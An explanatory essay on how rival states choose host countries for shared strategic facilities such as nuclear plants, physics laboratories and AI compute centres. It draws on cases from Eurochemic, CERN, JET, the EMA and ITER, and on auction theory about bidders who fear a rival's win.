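# Choosing host countries for strategic facilities shared by rival states

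## Why it matters who hosts a shared facility

States sometimes build and own a large facility together, such as a uranium plant, a physics laboratory or a computing centre. Joint ownership determines who pays and who votes, but not where the facility goes. A single large plant can stand in only one country, called the host, and the other members are non-hosts. The choice of location, called siting, can divide states that agree on nearly everything else. For example, France and Japan both wanted to host the ITER fusion reactor, though neither disputed that the members should build it together.

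Members could avoid a quarrel over hosting by each building a small plant at home, but they would lose some of the savings from scale that often led them to share. *Viability of Sharing Facilities for the Disposal of Spent Fuel*, a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, identifies economies of scale as a major motive for sharing underground nuclear waste stores.

The choice of host matters most for a strategic facility, meaning a plant, laboratory or computing centre whose control could give a state a military or economic advantage over its rivals.

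### What a host gains and what it bears

The most visible gain for the host is construction money. Before the war with Iran in 2026, Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The number of permanent jobs depends more on the kind of facility. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that American communities opposed to data centres complain that they bring few jobs and use a lot of power and water. A nuclear site can employ people for decades. Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that took over a shared reprocessing plant in the 1980s, still had about 248 employees in 2008.

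That plant, Eurochemic, also shows why a government might value the skills a facility brings more than the wages. Thirteen European states founded it in 1957 to recover usable fissile material from spent nuclear fuel. Belgium already had privileged access to American civilian nuclear knowledge because it had supplied uranium from the Congo. According to a brochure on the history of Eurochemic, the Belgian government applied to host the plant to keep the lead this access gave it. The plant was built beside the national nuclear research centre.

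A host also gains legal authority. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, data centres included. The claim is weaker than it sounds. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. A state may also claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so Washington has a legal hold on many buildings that stand in other countries. Whether either government can enforce its claim depends on its power over the site and on the company's cooperation. (The 48% is a rough figure: it rests on public announcements up to 2024 and uses money as a stand-in for computing capacity.)

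Physical control is harder for an outsider to contest, because the host's police are outside the gates and its grid powers the plant. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group convened by the IAEA, describes the extreme case, in which the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. The report calls this "breakout". It is a form of seizure, which means a host taking over a shared facility for its own use against the will of the other owners.

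The host also bears the costs of the site, which can outlast the partnership. France and Germany left Eurochemic soon after it opened because they wanted to build up their own industrial reprocessing. According to Eurochemic's *Achilles heel*, the shared plant, with a capacity of 60 tonnes of uranium a year, could not compete with theirs. Operations stopped in 1974. For years afterwards, more than 190 employees maintained the idle installations, which were kept under permanent safety surveillance, while governments considered a restart that never happened. The Belgian state took over the site and responsibility for its waste. Belgoprocess (2008) put the cost of dismantling at €175 million and the labour at 600 person-years, half as much again as the first estimate. A levy on electricity used in Belgium pays for such work. Belgian engineers did learn how to dismantle a reprocessing plant,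 but this fell well short of the lead in nuclear technology that the government had sought when it applied to be the host.

The host's population also faces the safety risk first. By the end of 2007, the dismantling had produced 1,530 tons of radioactive waste, and the processed material was stored in Belgium to await permanent disposal.

A host can become a target as well. On 1 March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iranian media justified the Bahrain strike by claiming that the site supported American military and intelligence work. Iran hit the Bahrain site again in July, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Amazon's centres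 in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

These were private facilities, but a shared one would be similarly exposed, because an enemy of any member could hurt that member by striking the host. The host may also have no say in what provokes the attack. According to CSIS, Washington did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments before the American strikes on Iran began. Joint ownership by rivals might reduce the danger from the owners, since each would be bombing its own property, but it would not restrain anyone else.

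### What rivalry changes

When friendly states share a facility, they mainly dispute who gets the benefits. Belgium's partners in Eurochemic, a plant designed to separate fissile material, could leave and build their own plants, losing little more than their investment. Belgium ended up as the sole owner, and the main consequence was that it had to pay for the cleanup. If the partners had been hostile states, every non-host would have had cause for alarm when the host became sole owner.

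Rivals compete for the benefits too, but each also fears what the other could do with the site. The harm a state suffers when its rival hosts is an externality, the economic term for a gain or loss that a decision causes to someone who is not a party to it.

Suppose that two states, A and B, would each gain 8 units of value from using a joint plant, and that the host would gain another 10. If A hosts and the two are friends, A gains 18 and B gains 8. B may bargain for part of the extra 10, but it is better off than with no plant even if it gets none. Now suppose they are rivals, and A's control of the site causes B a security loss worth 15 units. B ends up at minus 7 and will refuse to join unless A gives it at least 7 of its 18. If the security loss is 30, B ends up at minus 22, and A could not bring B back to zero even by giving up its entire gain. Money alone then cannot persuade B to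 join, so the two must change the site or what the host can do with it.

Real governments cannot look up such figures. A non-host has a reason to exaggerate its fears if it would be compensated for them, and a would-be host has a reason to dismiss those fears.

### The location problem as posed in 1946

The clearest early statement of the problem is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to study the control of atomic energy, and the US Secretary of State authorised a committee to work out proposals. Five consultants wrote the plan, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. The official edition, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), carried a notice that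 it was a basis for public discussion, not a statement of policy.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the facilities for every dangerous step towards a bomb, including uranium mines, separation plants and reactors that make plutonium. Nations would keep most research and the safer kinds of reactor, under licence. The consultants had considered leaving the dangerous plants in national hands under international inspection, but rejected this because of rivalry. Inspectors would have to prove what a nation intended to do with the plutonium from a lawful reactor, whereas if only the Authority could run such reactors, the existence of a national one would be a warning.

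International ownership of atomic plants did not settle where they would stand. In 1946 the main sites of the American bomb programme, Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States, and a change of legal owner would not have moved them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report conceded that other nations' only protection was to rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own. It argued that nations that feared the United States would feel safer only as the proposed Atomic Development Authority put similar plants inside their borders.

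*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set two conditions for choosing sites. Plutonium reactors release large amounts of heat as a by-product, so they should be built where people most need the energy. They should also be distributed to maintain a strategic balance, meaning that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the facilities on its soil. These conditions can conflict, since a country short of coal may also be the one its neighbours least want to have a plutonium reactor.

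The consultants put security first, so strategic considerations would decide which countries received dangerous plants. Each host could then choose the site within its borders that best suited its economy. The Authority could hand over the electricity at the plant and leave the host to distribute it. The consultants were content to let economics decide where to put reactors that posed no military danger, and suggested that nations might bid against one another for them. Countries with little coal, oil or water power would presumably offer the most.

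*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for a balance of plants among nations because the Authority could not defend its plants against the countries around them, and a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". Plants elsewhere would provide the protection, because if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and need not fall behind. The seizure would also be an unmistakable sign of hostile intent. The report proposed keeping stockpiles small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs, so that a nation that seized the plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, giving the others time to prepare.

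*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contains no list of hosts and no formula for dividing plants or stockpiles among them. The consultants wrote that a systematic plan for location would probably have to go into the Authority's charter, and they left both the drafting and the timetable to international negotiation. As a consequence of leaving the timetable open, they told American readers, the United States would still have such plants on its territory throughout the transition and so would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed. The same passage could give Soviet readers a reason to distrust the offer.

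The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union responded with a counterproposal. The talks had failed by the end of the year, though delegates continued to debate national quotas for atomic plants until 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The failure of the talks is therefore weak evidence against the siting rule in particular.

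### The same question for AI

Pooled AI compute means AI chips and data centres that several states pay for and govern together. Proposals for an international AI project raise the siting question again because an advanced data centre holds highly valuable assets in one place: specialised chips, software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Brookings warns that losing access to such a site could quickly become a strategic disadvantage, and that the host gains leverage that is hard to undo because moving the facility is so costly. The warning concerns American data centres abroad, most of them in friendly countries, and it applies more strongly when the host is a rival. Geography does little to narrow the choice, since developers can train a model far from its users.

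The rivals also start from unequal positions, as they did in 1946. The United States has an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a market analysis that Richardson and colleagues cite. But the nuclear comparison has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. They add that more nuclear weapons bring a state little further advantage once it can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious plateau like this. That makes it harder to say how much compute each rival would need on its own soil to feel safe.

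To settle who hosts, states have held votes, drawn lots and taken bids. They have also paid the loser, guaranteed each member a share of the work, divided a facility among several sites, chosen a neutral host, and bound the host with treaties.

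## Choosing a single site by vote, lot or bid

States that want a single site have to agree on who picks it and by what rule. European governments have tried expert rankings, votes and lots to choose sites for shared laboratories and agencies, and each method has failed at least once. Economic theory is the best guide to bids in money.

### CERN's accelerator: a ranking, a ballot and a redesign

In the 1960s CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wanted to build an accelerator that would take protons to 300 GeV (billion electronvolts), more than ten times the energy of its existing machine. Nearly everyone involved assumed it would need a second laboratory in another country. The planned ring was 2.4 kilometres across, and the land beside the Geneva laboratory looked too small to hold it on the surface. Many also thought it fair for another region to get the contracts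 and skills. CERN sent its requirements to governments in June 1964, and within a year nine states had offered 22 sites. The historian Dominique Pestre followed the contest through CERN's files in *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (1992).

Early on, CERN's managers planned to settle the site last, so that no government could make its funding conditional on winning the site. They also tried to keep the choice technical. Each country had to cut its offers to one, though Italy kept two. In December 1966 the president of the CERN Council, where the member states vote, proposed a panel of three senior delegates from the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland, none of which had offered a site. The panel scored every candidate site on construction, technical operation and how willing people would be to move there. The Council would then narrow the field to three by having each delegation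 list its three favourite sites, and would choose the winner in a second ballot once it was clear which states were joining the project.

The panel reported in December 1967. No site came first in all three categories; the French and Italian sites led in two, and the Greek one came last in every category. Within two months every government except the French, whose site had come out best, had sent in criticisms. The Belgian delegation objected that adding a mark for the hardness of the ground to a mark for the climate requires a subjective judgement about how much each matters. The objection is a good one, because whoever sets the weights can change the winner, and it applies to any scoring scheme, including the one the European Union uses for bids to host AI gigafactories.

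The ballots never took place. In December 1968 the delegates could not agree whether to vote before they knew who was joining, or whether a state that had offered a site but promised no money could vote at all. Both questions mattered because a government that votes before it commits can walk away if it loses. A year later Germany confirmed that it would take part, but added that its cabinet would reconsider if the others did not choose the German site, Drensteinfurt. Ministers from six countries were due to choose the site on 28 and 29 January 1970, but Germany asked for a postponement and the meeting collapsed. Pestre, who could not yet consult the government archives, thinks the Germans had realised that Drensteinfurt would lose. He also repeats a report that France had by then agreed to back the Belgian site if Belgium bought French Mirage fighters.

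Germany had no formal veto, because CERN's rules let a member stay out of a programme without stopping the others. But Britain had already refused to join in 1968, and Germany was the largest contributor, so its departure might have ended the project.

Within a month, on 23 February 1970, John Adams, the engineer in charge, proposed building the accelerator next to the existing laboratory instead. The ring would be smaller, would start with only half its magnets, and would lie in a tunnel about 30 metres down, so only a few buildings would stand on the surface. The old accelerator would feed protons into the new one. In March Adams put the extra cost at 750 million Swiss francs, compared with 1,431 million for the earlier plan. Europhysics News (1970) reported that the proposal was meant to attract every member state and secure the future of the Geneva laboratory.

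Physicists liked the site but not the initial energy of 150 GeV, because a rival American machine would soon reach 400 GeV. So the planned ring was enlarged again, to 2.2 kilometres across, almost the width that planners had ruled out for Geneva a few years earlier. Britain rejoined the project in December 1970, and the Council approved it in February 1971, with only Denmark and Greece staying out. The machine reached 400 GeV in June 1976.

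CERN's *This month 50 years ago* (2019) credits the redesign with breaking the deadlock. Each government probably found it easier to drop its own bid because no rival would win a new laboratory. But Adams had also halved the price, and Britain had a new government, so we cannot tell from this case how much the choice of site achieved by itself. An engineering assumption can create a political contest, as the assumption that the ring had to be on the surface did here.

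### JET: ministers who all had to agree

The European Community had a similar quarrel over the Joint European Torus (JET), a large nuclear fusion experiment. A design team started work in 1973 at Culham, a British fusion laboratory in Oxfordshire, and finished the conceptual design in 1975. By then the governments were arguing over the site.

Sheffield (1983), in *The Joint European Torus*, described how a committee rated six candidate sites. Ispra, the Community's own research centre in northern Italy, was "excellent" for electrical power and for living conditions. In the first ratings, Culham was only "fair" for living conditions and for the safe handling of tritium, a radioactive fuel. The European Commission, the Community's executive, proposed Ispra, but Britain, France and Germany all opposed it. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels then backed a different test, that the host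 should already have a major fusion laboratory. Culham and the German sites of Garching and Jülich met this test, but Ispra did not. There was a decent scientific case for the new test, but it also removed the candidate that three large states opposed.

Ministers settled almost everything else before choosing the site. The British energy minister Alex Eadie described the terms to the House of Commons in November 1976 (Hansard 1976). The Community would pay 80% of the cost and the participating fusion laboratories 10%. The host would pay the last 10% as a host premium, an extra share in return for having the facility. It would also prepare the site at its own expense and take over the buildings and liabilities when the experiment ended. Denmark had proposed the premium, and the smaller states in particular wanted one. The premium made hosting less attractive, but because every candidate would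 pay the same 10%, it could not show which state valued the machine most.

The Commission also suggested that, if ministers had not agreed by the end of 1976, it should choose the site itself, on a recommendation passed by a two-thirds majority of JET's governing council. Eadie called this "entirely contrary to the accepted principles" of Community decision-making. Britain also had a more practical reason to object, because the Commission still favoured Ispra.

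The search for consensus continued, and in March 1977 research ministers narrowed the choice to Culham or Garching, as Eadie told Parliament (Hansard, 1977). Heads of government failed to decide in June and passed the question to foreign ministers, who failed to decide on 26 July (Hansard, 1977) and again in September. In mid-October foreign ministers accepted a compromise on management and staff, and on 25 October research ministers agreed on Culham.

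Sheffield's chronology gives no vote count for that meeting. It notes that Britain had helped Germany end the hijacking of a Lufthansa airliner at Mogadishu a few days earlier. Gratitude may have softened the German position, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this.

The delay nearly ended the JET project. The opposition MP Tom King asked how many staff Culham had lost while governments argued (Hansard, 1978). Sheffield advised later projects to fix the decision rule at the start, use a carefully designed majority vote, and give nobody a veto. Sheffield added that "the best site is the site chosen", provided it meets the minimum requirements.

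That advice is sensible for friendly states, which lose more from another year of talks than from a slightly worse site. But a state that fears the host may reasonably prefer the delay.

### The European Medicines Agency: a vote that ended in a lot

The European Union had to move its medicines regulator, the European Medicines Agency, out of London because Britain was leaving. The move is a good test of voting, even though the agency is not a strategic facility, because governments fixed the rule months before they used it. In June 2017 the 27 remaining states agreed to decide by ballot (Mezher, 2017, *Decision on EMA Relocation Set for November, Council Agrees on Bidding Procedure*). Nineteen cities applied, and three withdrew before the vote on 20 November.

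In the first round of voting on the EMA's new home, each state named a first, second and third preference, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amsterdam to be new home of the EMA*. Milan led with 25 votes, ahead of Amsterdam and Copenhagen with 20 each, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Amsterdam Beats Out Milan in EMA HQ Tie-Breaker* (2017). In the second round between these three, Milan got 12 votes, two short of a majority, while Amsterdam got 9 and Copenhagen 5. Nordic Life Science's *Amsterdam selected as new location for EMA* reports that most of Copenhagen's support then moved to Amsterdam, and the last round ended 13 to 13. The Estonian minister chairing the meeting drew lots, and Amsterdam won.

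Amsterdam and Milan tied in the final vote to host the European Medicines Agency because one of the 27 governments abstained. Slovakia did so out of annoyance that Bratislava had been eliminated, according to pharmaphorum's *Amsterdam wins EMA bid after nail-biting tie* (2017). The tallies come from diplomats because the Council published no official account, as Baczynska noted in *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*. After Amsterdam won the draw, Italy's Europe minister, Sandro Gozi, compared the result to "losing a final on penalties". Governments voted the same day on a new home for the European Banking Authority. Dublin and Paris tied after three rounds, and Paris won the draw, EUobserver (2017) reported.

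The procedure produced two hosts in one day, whereas the JET talks had taken about two years to produce one. But drawing lots gives both finalists the same chance, even if one wants to host far more than the other or would alarm its neighbours by hosting. The voting rounds can also eliminate a city early if every state would accept it but few rank it first.

Italy and the city of Milan challenged the choice of Amsterdam in court. On 14 July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected their case, along with the European Parliament's challenge to the choice of Bratislava for the European Labour Authority. The judges held that the member governments had made these choices collectively as governments, not as the Council, which is an EU institution, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rejects appeals challenging decisions to locate EMA’s seat in Amsterdam*. The governments' decision on Amsterdam had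 no binding effect in EU law, according to the official summary of the Court of Justice of the EU's *Joined Cases C-106/19 and C-232/19* (2022).

Only the EU's co-legislators, the Parliament and the Council, can decide where an agency has its seat, according to the summary of the rulings in *Judgments on the selection of the seats of EU agencies* (Buchta, 2022). Amsterdam kept the agency because the two institutions had named the city as its seat in a 2018 regulation. The 2017 ballot and draw were therefore a political promise that was not legally binding, and the Parliament could have declined to honour it.

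The European Parliament and the Council now choose sites together. In February 2024, they held joint hearings with the nine candidate cities for the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, then picked Frankfurt in a joint ballot in which each institution had the same number of votes.

### Sealed bids

A vote records only which site a state prefers, while bids can also record how strongly. In the 1940s, the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster devised a bidding procedure for heirs who must share something they cannot divide, such as a house, and it also works for a facility.

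Suppose three states, A, B and N, own a project equally. Each secretly bids what hosting would be worth to it. A bids 90, B bids 60 and N bids 30. The highest bidder, A, hosts. Each state has a claim to a third of its own bid, which is 30 for A, 20 for B and 10 for N. Hosting is worth 60 more to A than its claim, so A pays 60 into a pot. B takes 20 from the pot and N takes 10. The remaining 30 is split equally, 10 to each state. Overall, A pays a net 50, B receives 30 and N receives 20.

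Each state ends up with 10 more than a third of what it thinks the site is worth. A has a site it values at 90 and has paid 50, so it gains 40, compared with a fair third of 30. No government has to argue about what the site is worth to the others.

The method's weakness is that it relies on honest bids. If B guesses that A will bid about 90, it can bid 89 instead of 60 and collect 36.4 instead of 30. If A guesses that B will bid 60, it can bid 61 and pay only 37.1 instead of 50. If both try this at once, B wins a site that A values more, and B's gain drops from 30 to about 10. Heirs may know too little about each other to risk it, but governments have intelligence services and can commission economic studies to justify their bids.

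### When the bidders are rivals

Knaster's procedure also assumes that a loser does not care who wins. Now let A and B be rivals. Each loses 70 if the other hosts, and nobody is harmed if N hosts. Before any payments, the three possible hosts give these results:

| Host | Value to A | Value to B | Value to N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | −70 | 0 | 20 |
| B | −70 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

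The lowest bidder is now the best host, but Knaster's procedure still picks A because it counts only the value of hosting to the host. B would receive 30 but lose 70, for a net loss of 40. B will therefore block the project if it can, since blocking would leave it at zero.

An ordinary auction does no better. Suppose an outside seller offers the facility to the highest bidder. A would pay up to 160, the sum of the 90 it gains by hosting and the 70 it would lose if B hosted. B would likewise pay up to 130. N drops out at 30, and A wins at a price of about 130, well above the 90 it gains by hosting. Fear of a rival hosting has raised the price, and the facility has gone to the wrong state. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out more generally, in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, that standard auctions need not be efficient when bidders care who else wins,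 even if everyone knows everyone's values.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that a state sometimes does best by not bidding. Suppose hosting were worth only 20 to A, with the other figures unchanged. If B enters a sealed auction, A will bid up to 90 to stop it. B must then pay about 90 for a site worth 60, or lose and suffer 70. If B credibly stays out, A has no reason to bid more than 20, so N wins with 30 and B is unharmed.

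*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out a procedure that takes the fears into account, for a seller who wants as much money as possible. Its motivating case was Ukraine, which inherited Soviet missiles that other countries might have wanted to buy, and which received large payments from the United States and Russia as it gave them up. The paper also mentions the siting of international institutions, such as the European Central Bank, as an application.

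In the model one seller has one indivisible object. Buyer *i* values it at $v_i$, and if *i* gets it, each other buyer *j* suffers a harm $h_{ij}$. Buyers may refuse to take part, in which case the seller cannot charge them, but refusing does not protect them from the harm. Write $w_i$ for buyer *i*'s worst fear, the largest harm that any other buyer's winning could do to it. The three economists proved that, when everyone knows all these numbers, the most the seller can collect is (ignoring a tiny discount that makes buyers strictly prefer to take part):

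$$R=\sum_i w_i+\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\Big(v_i-\sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}\Big)\Big\}$$

The large bracket holds a buyer's own value minus the harm its winning does to everyone else. The object goes to the buyer with the highest figure, or stays with the seller if every buyer's figure is negative. So the outcome is efficient, meaning it gives the highest total value, although the seller cares only about money.

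For A, B and N the bracketed figures are 20, −10 and 30, the totals in the table. N gets the facility and pays 30. A and B get nothing and pay 70 each, so the seller collects 170. A and B each pay because the seller threatens to give the facility to the other if they refuse to take part. In the case that resembles Ukraine's, where any buyer's winning would do more harm than good, the seller does best to sell to nobody and still charge each buyer the amount it would lose under the outcome it fears most.

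The efficient result depends on everyone knowing each buyer's value and the harm it would cause. Jehiel and colleagues also studied buyers who privately know both. The harm a buyer would do to others doesn't affect what it is willing to pay, so the seller can't separately infer that harm from the bid and has to use an average. The seller may then sell to an unusually dangerous buyer that bid high. It may also refuse a sale that would increase the total benefit, because refusing brings in more money.

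States that own a facility together differ from this seller because they are both sellers and buyers, and no outsider is ready to punish a reluctant member by giving the plant to its enemy. They can also pay one another, whereas the proof that buyers will not collude against the seller assumes that they cannot. The test for choosing a host still applies to them, and it is the host's own gain minus the harm to everyone else.

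To apply that test, each state would have to report how much it values each possible host, and states could easily slant these reports. N beats A by only 10 in the example, so if A claimed that hosting was worth 101 instead of 90, its total would rise to 31 and it would win. An auditor could check a claim about construction jobs, but could hardly check one about how much a government fears its neighbour.

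### What a veto does to each procedure

Without a veto, B can lose badly in a majority vote. In a direct vote between N and A, N would win two to one because B and N would both prefer N. N would beat B in the same way. But A could offer N 35 for its support, more than the 30 N would gain by hosting. A would keep 55, N would have 35, and B would be outvoted and left at minus 70. B would block this deal if it had a veto.

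Drawing lots works less well here than it did in Brussels. If each of the three states has an equal chance, A can expect an average of 6.7, N 10 and B minus 3.3. B would therefore refuse to enter the draw unless somebody paid it to. Even a state that entered could veto a result it disliked, so drawing lots is worthwhile only if the members have already bound themselves to accept the result.

When states bid, a veto removes the threat that made A and B pay so much in the auction model. A state that says no now gets zero instead of minus 70, so any agreement has to leave every member at zero or better. N can meet this condition by hosting, paying 10 each to A and B, and keeping 10.

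The same veto lets any of the three hold out for most of the gain. A might refuse to sign unless it receives 25 of the 30. Germany did something like this at CERN in 1969, and the other governments could not be sure whether it was bluffing. It stood to lose prestige and contracts but, as far as the record shows, did not fear for its security.

Choosing a site is easier when a host like N is available. If N cannot host, A is the only host with a positive total, and it must give B at least 70 of its 90 to win B's consent. The members of ITER deadlocked between a French site and a Japanese one, and ended up bargaining over what the loser would get.

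## Paying the loser: the ITER contest between France and Japan

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can be a practical source of energy. Its core is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot gas away from the walls. The project grew out of a 1985 summit at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cooperate on fusion. By mid-2003 the parties negotiating to build it included China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

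Some of the ITER partners had already failed to agree on a site once. In 1991 Japan, the European Community and the United States each offered to house the team that would design the reactor, and none would withdraw. According to *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021), a task force judged a single site best, and its list of drawbacks to using several was twice as long as its list of advantages. The governments still split the team among Naka, Garching and San Diego and made Moscow the formal seat of its council, but they could not divide the reactor itself among several countries.

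### Six parties, evenly split

A group of Canadian industrialists and academics made the first offer in April 2001, for a site in Ontario. Spain then proposed Vandellòs, France proposed Cadarache and Japan proposed Rokkasho, according to the ITER Organization's *28 June 2005*. The European Union had to drop one of its two sites, and on 26 November 2003 its research ministers unanimously chose Cadarache, which already had a large French nuclear research centre. In return, Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions to ITER, which went to Barcelona. Bernard Bigot, who later ran ITER, called this "the price to pay" for moving on, though he suggested it was wrong on technical grounds. The Canadians withdrew in December, leaving only Cadarache and Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan with a uranium enrichment plant and a nuclear waste store.

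China and Russia backed Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea backed Rokkasho. Each camp pressed the other's supporters to change sides, according to the ITER Organization's *20 years ago, the ITER site decision*. But a four-to-two majority would have been of limited use, because no treaty yet bound the parties and an outvoted one could leave with its money and expertise.

Ministers met in Reston, Virginia, shortly before Christmas 2003 and failed to choose a site. They said in their communiqué that they had "two excellent sites" and needed further evaluation. They also asked the ITER team to study a "broader approach" to fusion, meaning extra facilities that researchers would need alongside the reactor, which gave the parties something new to trade.

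The ITER parties left the choice of site until almost everything else was settled. In *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (Physics Today, 2004), the American physicist Barry Barish blamed the impasse on this. He contrasted ITER with the Superconducting Super Collider, for which the United States chose a site in Texas before asking other countries to join. Congress cancelled that project in 1993, and Barish thought the lack of early partners was one reason. CERN's managers had also planned to settle their site last. ITER shows the drawback of choosing the site last, which is that the parties then have little left to offer one another.

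In January 2004 the United States publicly backed Rokkasho for the first time, as AFP's *US backs Japanese site to host nuclear fusion project* (2004) reported. Many Europeans saw the move as revenge for French opposition to the war in Iraq. Some scientists thought the United States might have a better chance of hosting a future particle collider if Japan got ITER. American officials refused to discuss the preference further, so both explanations remain guesses.

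The technical arguments did not settle the contest, because ITER's own evaluation team had already found both sites acceptable. Critics of Cadarache pointed out that it was about 95 kilometres from a seaport, so ITER's largest components would need a long journey by road. Rokkasho was next to a port, but its critics worried about earthquakes, according to Science's *Compromise Deal Hinges on a Graceful Runner-Up* (2004). Experts discussed the sites in Vienna in February and planned to meet again in June.

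The offers of money did not show which side wanted ITER more, because they matched. By February 2004 Europe and Japan had each promised to pay 48% of the $5 billion budget if chosen. In June both offered to pay nearly half of ITER plus half of a facility for testing materials. Each side also favoured giving the other a consolation prize. European officials thought Rokkasho would be perfect for the materials facility, while Satoru Ohtake of Japan's education ministry told Science that Japan would favour splitting up the project if it got the tokamak.

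### The threat to build without Japan

In the autumn of 2004 a deal seemed close. Europe would pay 58% of ITER's cost, Japan 18% and the other four parties 10% each, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005). The shares added up to 116%, and the extra 16% would pay for fusion facilities in Japan. Japan would also receive more industrial contracts than its 18% contribution justified.

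But the two sides disagreed about what they were negotiating. On 9 September Japan had submitted a written proposal on the roles of the host and the non-host, which would apply whichever side won the site. Ohtake, one of Japan's negotiators, complained that Europe would not discuss the roles separately from the site. In Ohtake's view, Europe wanted Cadarache at the "cheapest possible" price.

Europe then increased the pressure. On 16 November the European Commission (2004) proposed that, if the six could not agree, the EU should build ITER "in the broadest possible partnership". Ten days later, research ministers confirmed their support for Cadarache and offered Japan a "privileged partnership" (Times Higher Education, *Council calls for 'privileged partnership' compromise with Japan over ITER site*, 2004). China and Russia were the likely partners if Europe went ahead without Japan. France,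 Italy, Spain and Switzerland had volunteered to pay more.

Before this threat, a deadlock meant that nobody got ITER. Now, if Japan refused, Europe might build the reactor at Cadarache without giving Japan a share or compensation. Japan could veto an agreement among six parties, but not a European project with fewer members. Europe would also lose Japanese money and expertise if it went ahead alone. Achilleas Mitsos, the Commission's chief negotiator, admitted that building without Japan would be a failure.

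On 12 April 2005 the European research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, and the Japanese science minister, Noriaki Nakayama, agreed to speed up talks on the two roles. They hoped to agree on the site before the G8 summit in July, according to Agence Europe's *EU and Japan hope to reach agreement on site of ITER project* (2005). Officials agreed on the terms in Geneva on 5 May. On 28 June ministers from all six parties met in Moscow and chose Cadarache.

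Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, said that Japan gave way because more delay would have harmed both ITER and fusion research (Physics Today, *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan*, 2005). The cost of hosting probably mattered as well, since it worried Japan's Finance Ministry (Kyodo, *Japan remains committed to ITER bid, says official*, 2005).

### The Joint Paper, term by term

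The Geneva terms fill two pages, which ministers attached to their Moscow declaration as a "Joint Paper". Japan and the European Union's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) assigns duties to a "Host" and a "non-Host" without stating which party is which. These are its main terms:

- **Construction:** The host pays 50% of the estimated cost and prepares the site at its own expense. The non-host pays 10%, the same as each of the other four parties.
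- **Components:** The host uses part of its 50% to buy components from the non-host's industry, worth 10% of all procurement. The non-host therefore supplies 20% of the components while paying 10% of the cost. The two choose these components jointly, based on the non-host's wishes.
- **Staff:** The host gives up a tenth of all posts, so it provides 40% of the staff and the non-host 20%.
- **Leadership:** The host supports a suitably qualified candidate from the non-host for Director-General, the head of the organisation. Some headquarters functions, including many council meetings, take place in the non-host's territory.
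- **Votes:** The host accepts a weighted voting system that prevents it from dominating the council.
- **Broader Approach:** The host and the non-host each put €339 million into fusion projects on the non-host's soil. The non-host picks the projects from an agreed list.
- **Successor:** If the parties build a demonstration power plant, called DEMO, through international cooperation, the host supports the non-host's bid for it.

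The Commission had estimated the construction cost at €4.57 billion in November 2004. If all of that went on components, the terms would work out as follows:

| | Host | Non-host | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for construction | €2,285m (50%) | €457m (10%) | €457m (10%) |
| Supplies in components | €1,828m (40%) | €914m (20%) | €457m (10%) |
| Pays into the Broader Approach | €339m | €339m | 0 |
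| Has Broader Approach projects on its soil | 0 | €678m | 0 |

The non-host pays €796 million in total. The host sends it €457 million in extra orders and €339 million for projects in the non-host country. On paper, this side payment equals everything the non-host spends, but an order for components is worth less than the same amount in cash because the non-host's companies have to make the components. Their gain is the profit, jobs and skills.

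The other four parties got no such payment, although two of them had supported the loser. South Korea unofficially objected that Japan would gain so much more than other non-hosts, according to AFP's *Japan to ask EU to 'joint host' revolutionary nuclear reactor* (2005). Paying only the losing bidder also rewards states for bidding, so a government that doesn't want a facility might offer a site just to be paid for withdrawing it. Nothing suggests that Japan did this, but a European negotiator had predicted before the deadlock that Japan would not defend Rokkasho to the end.

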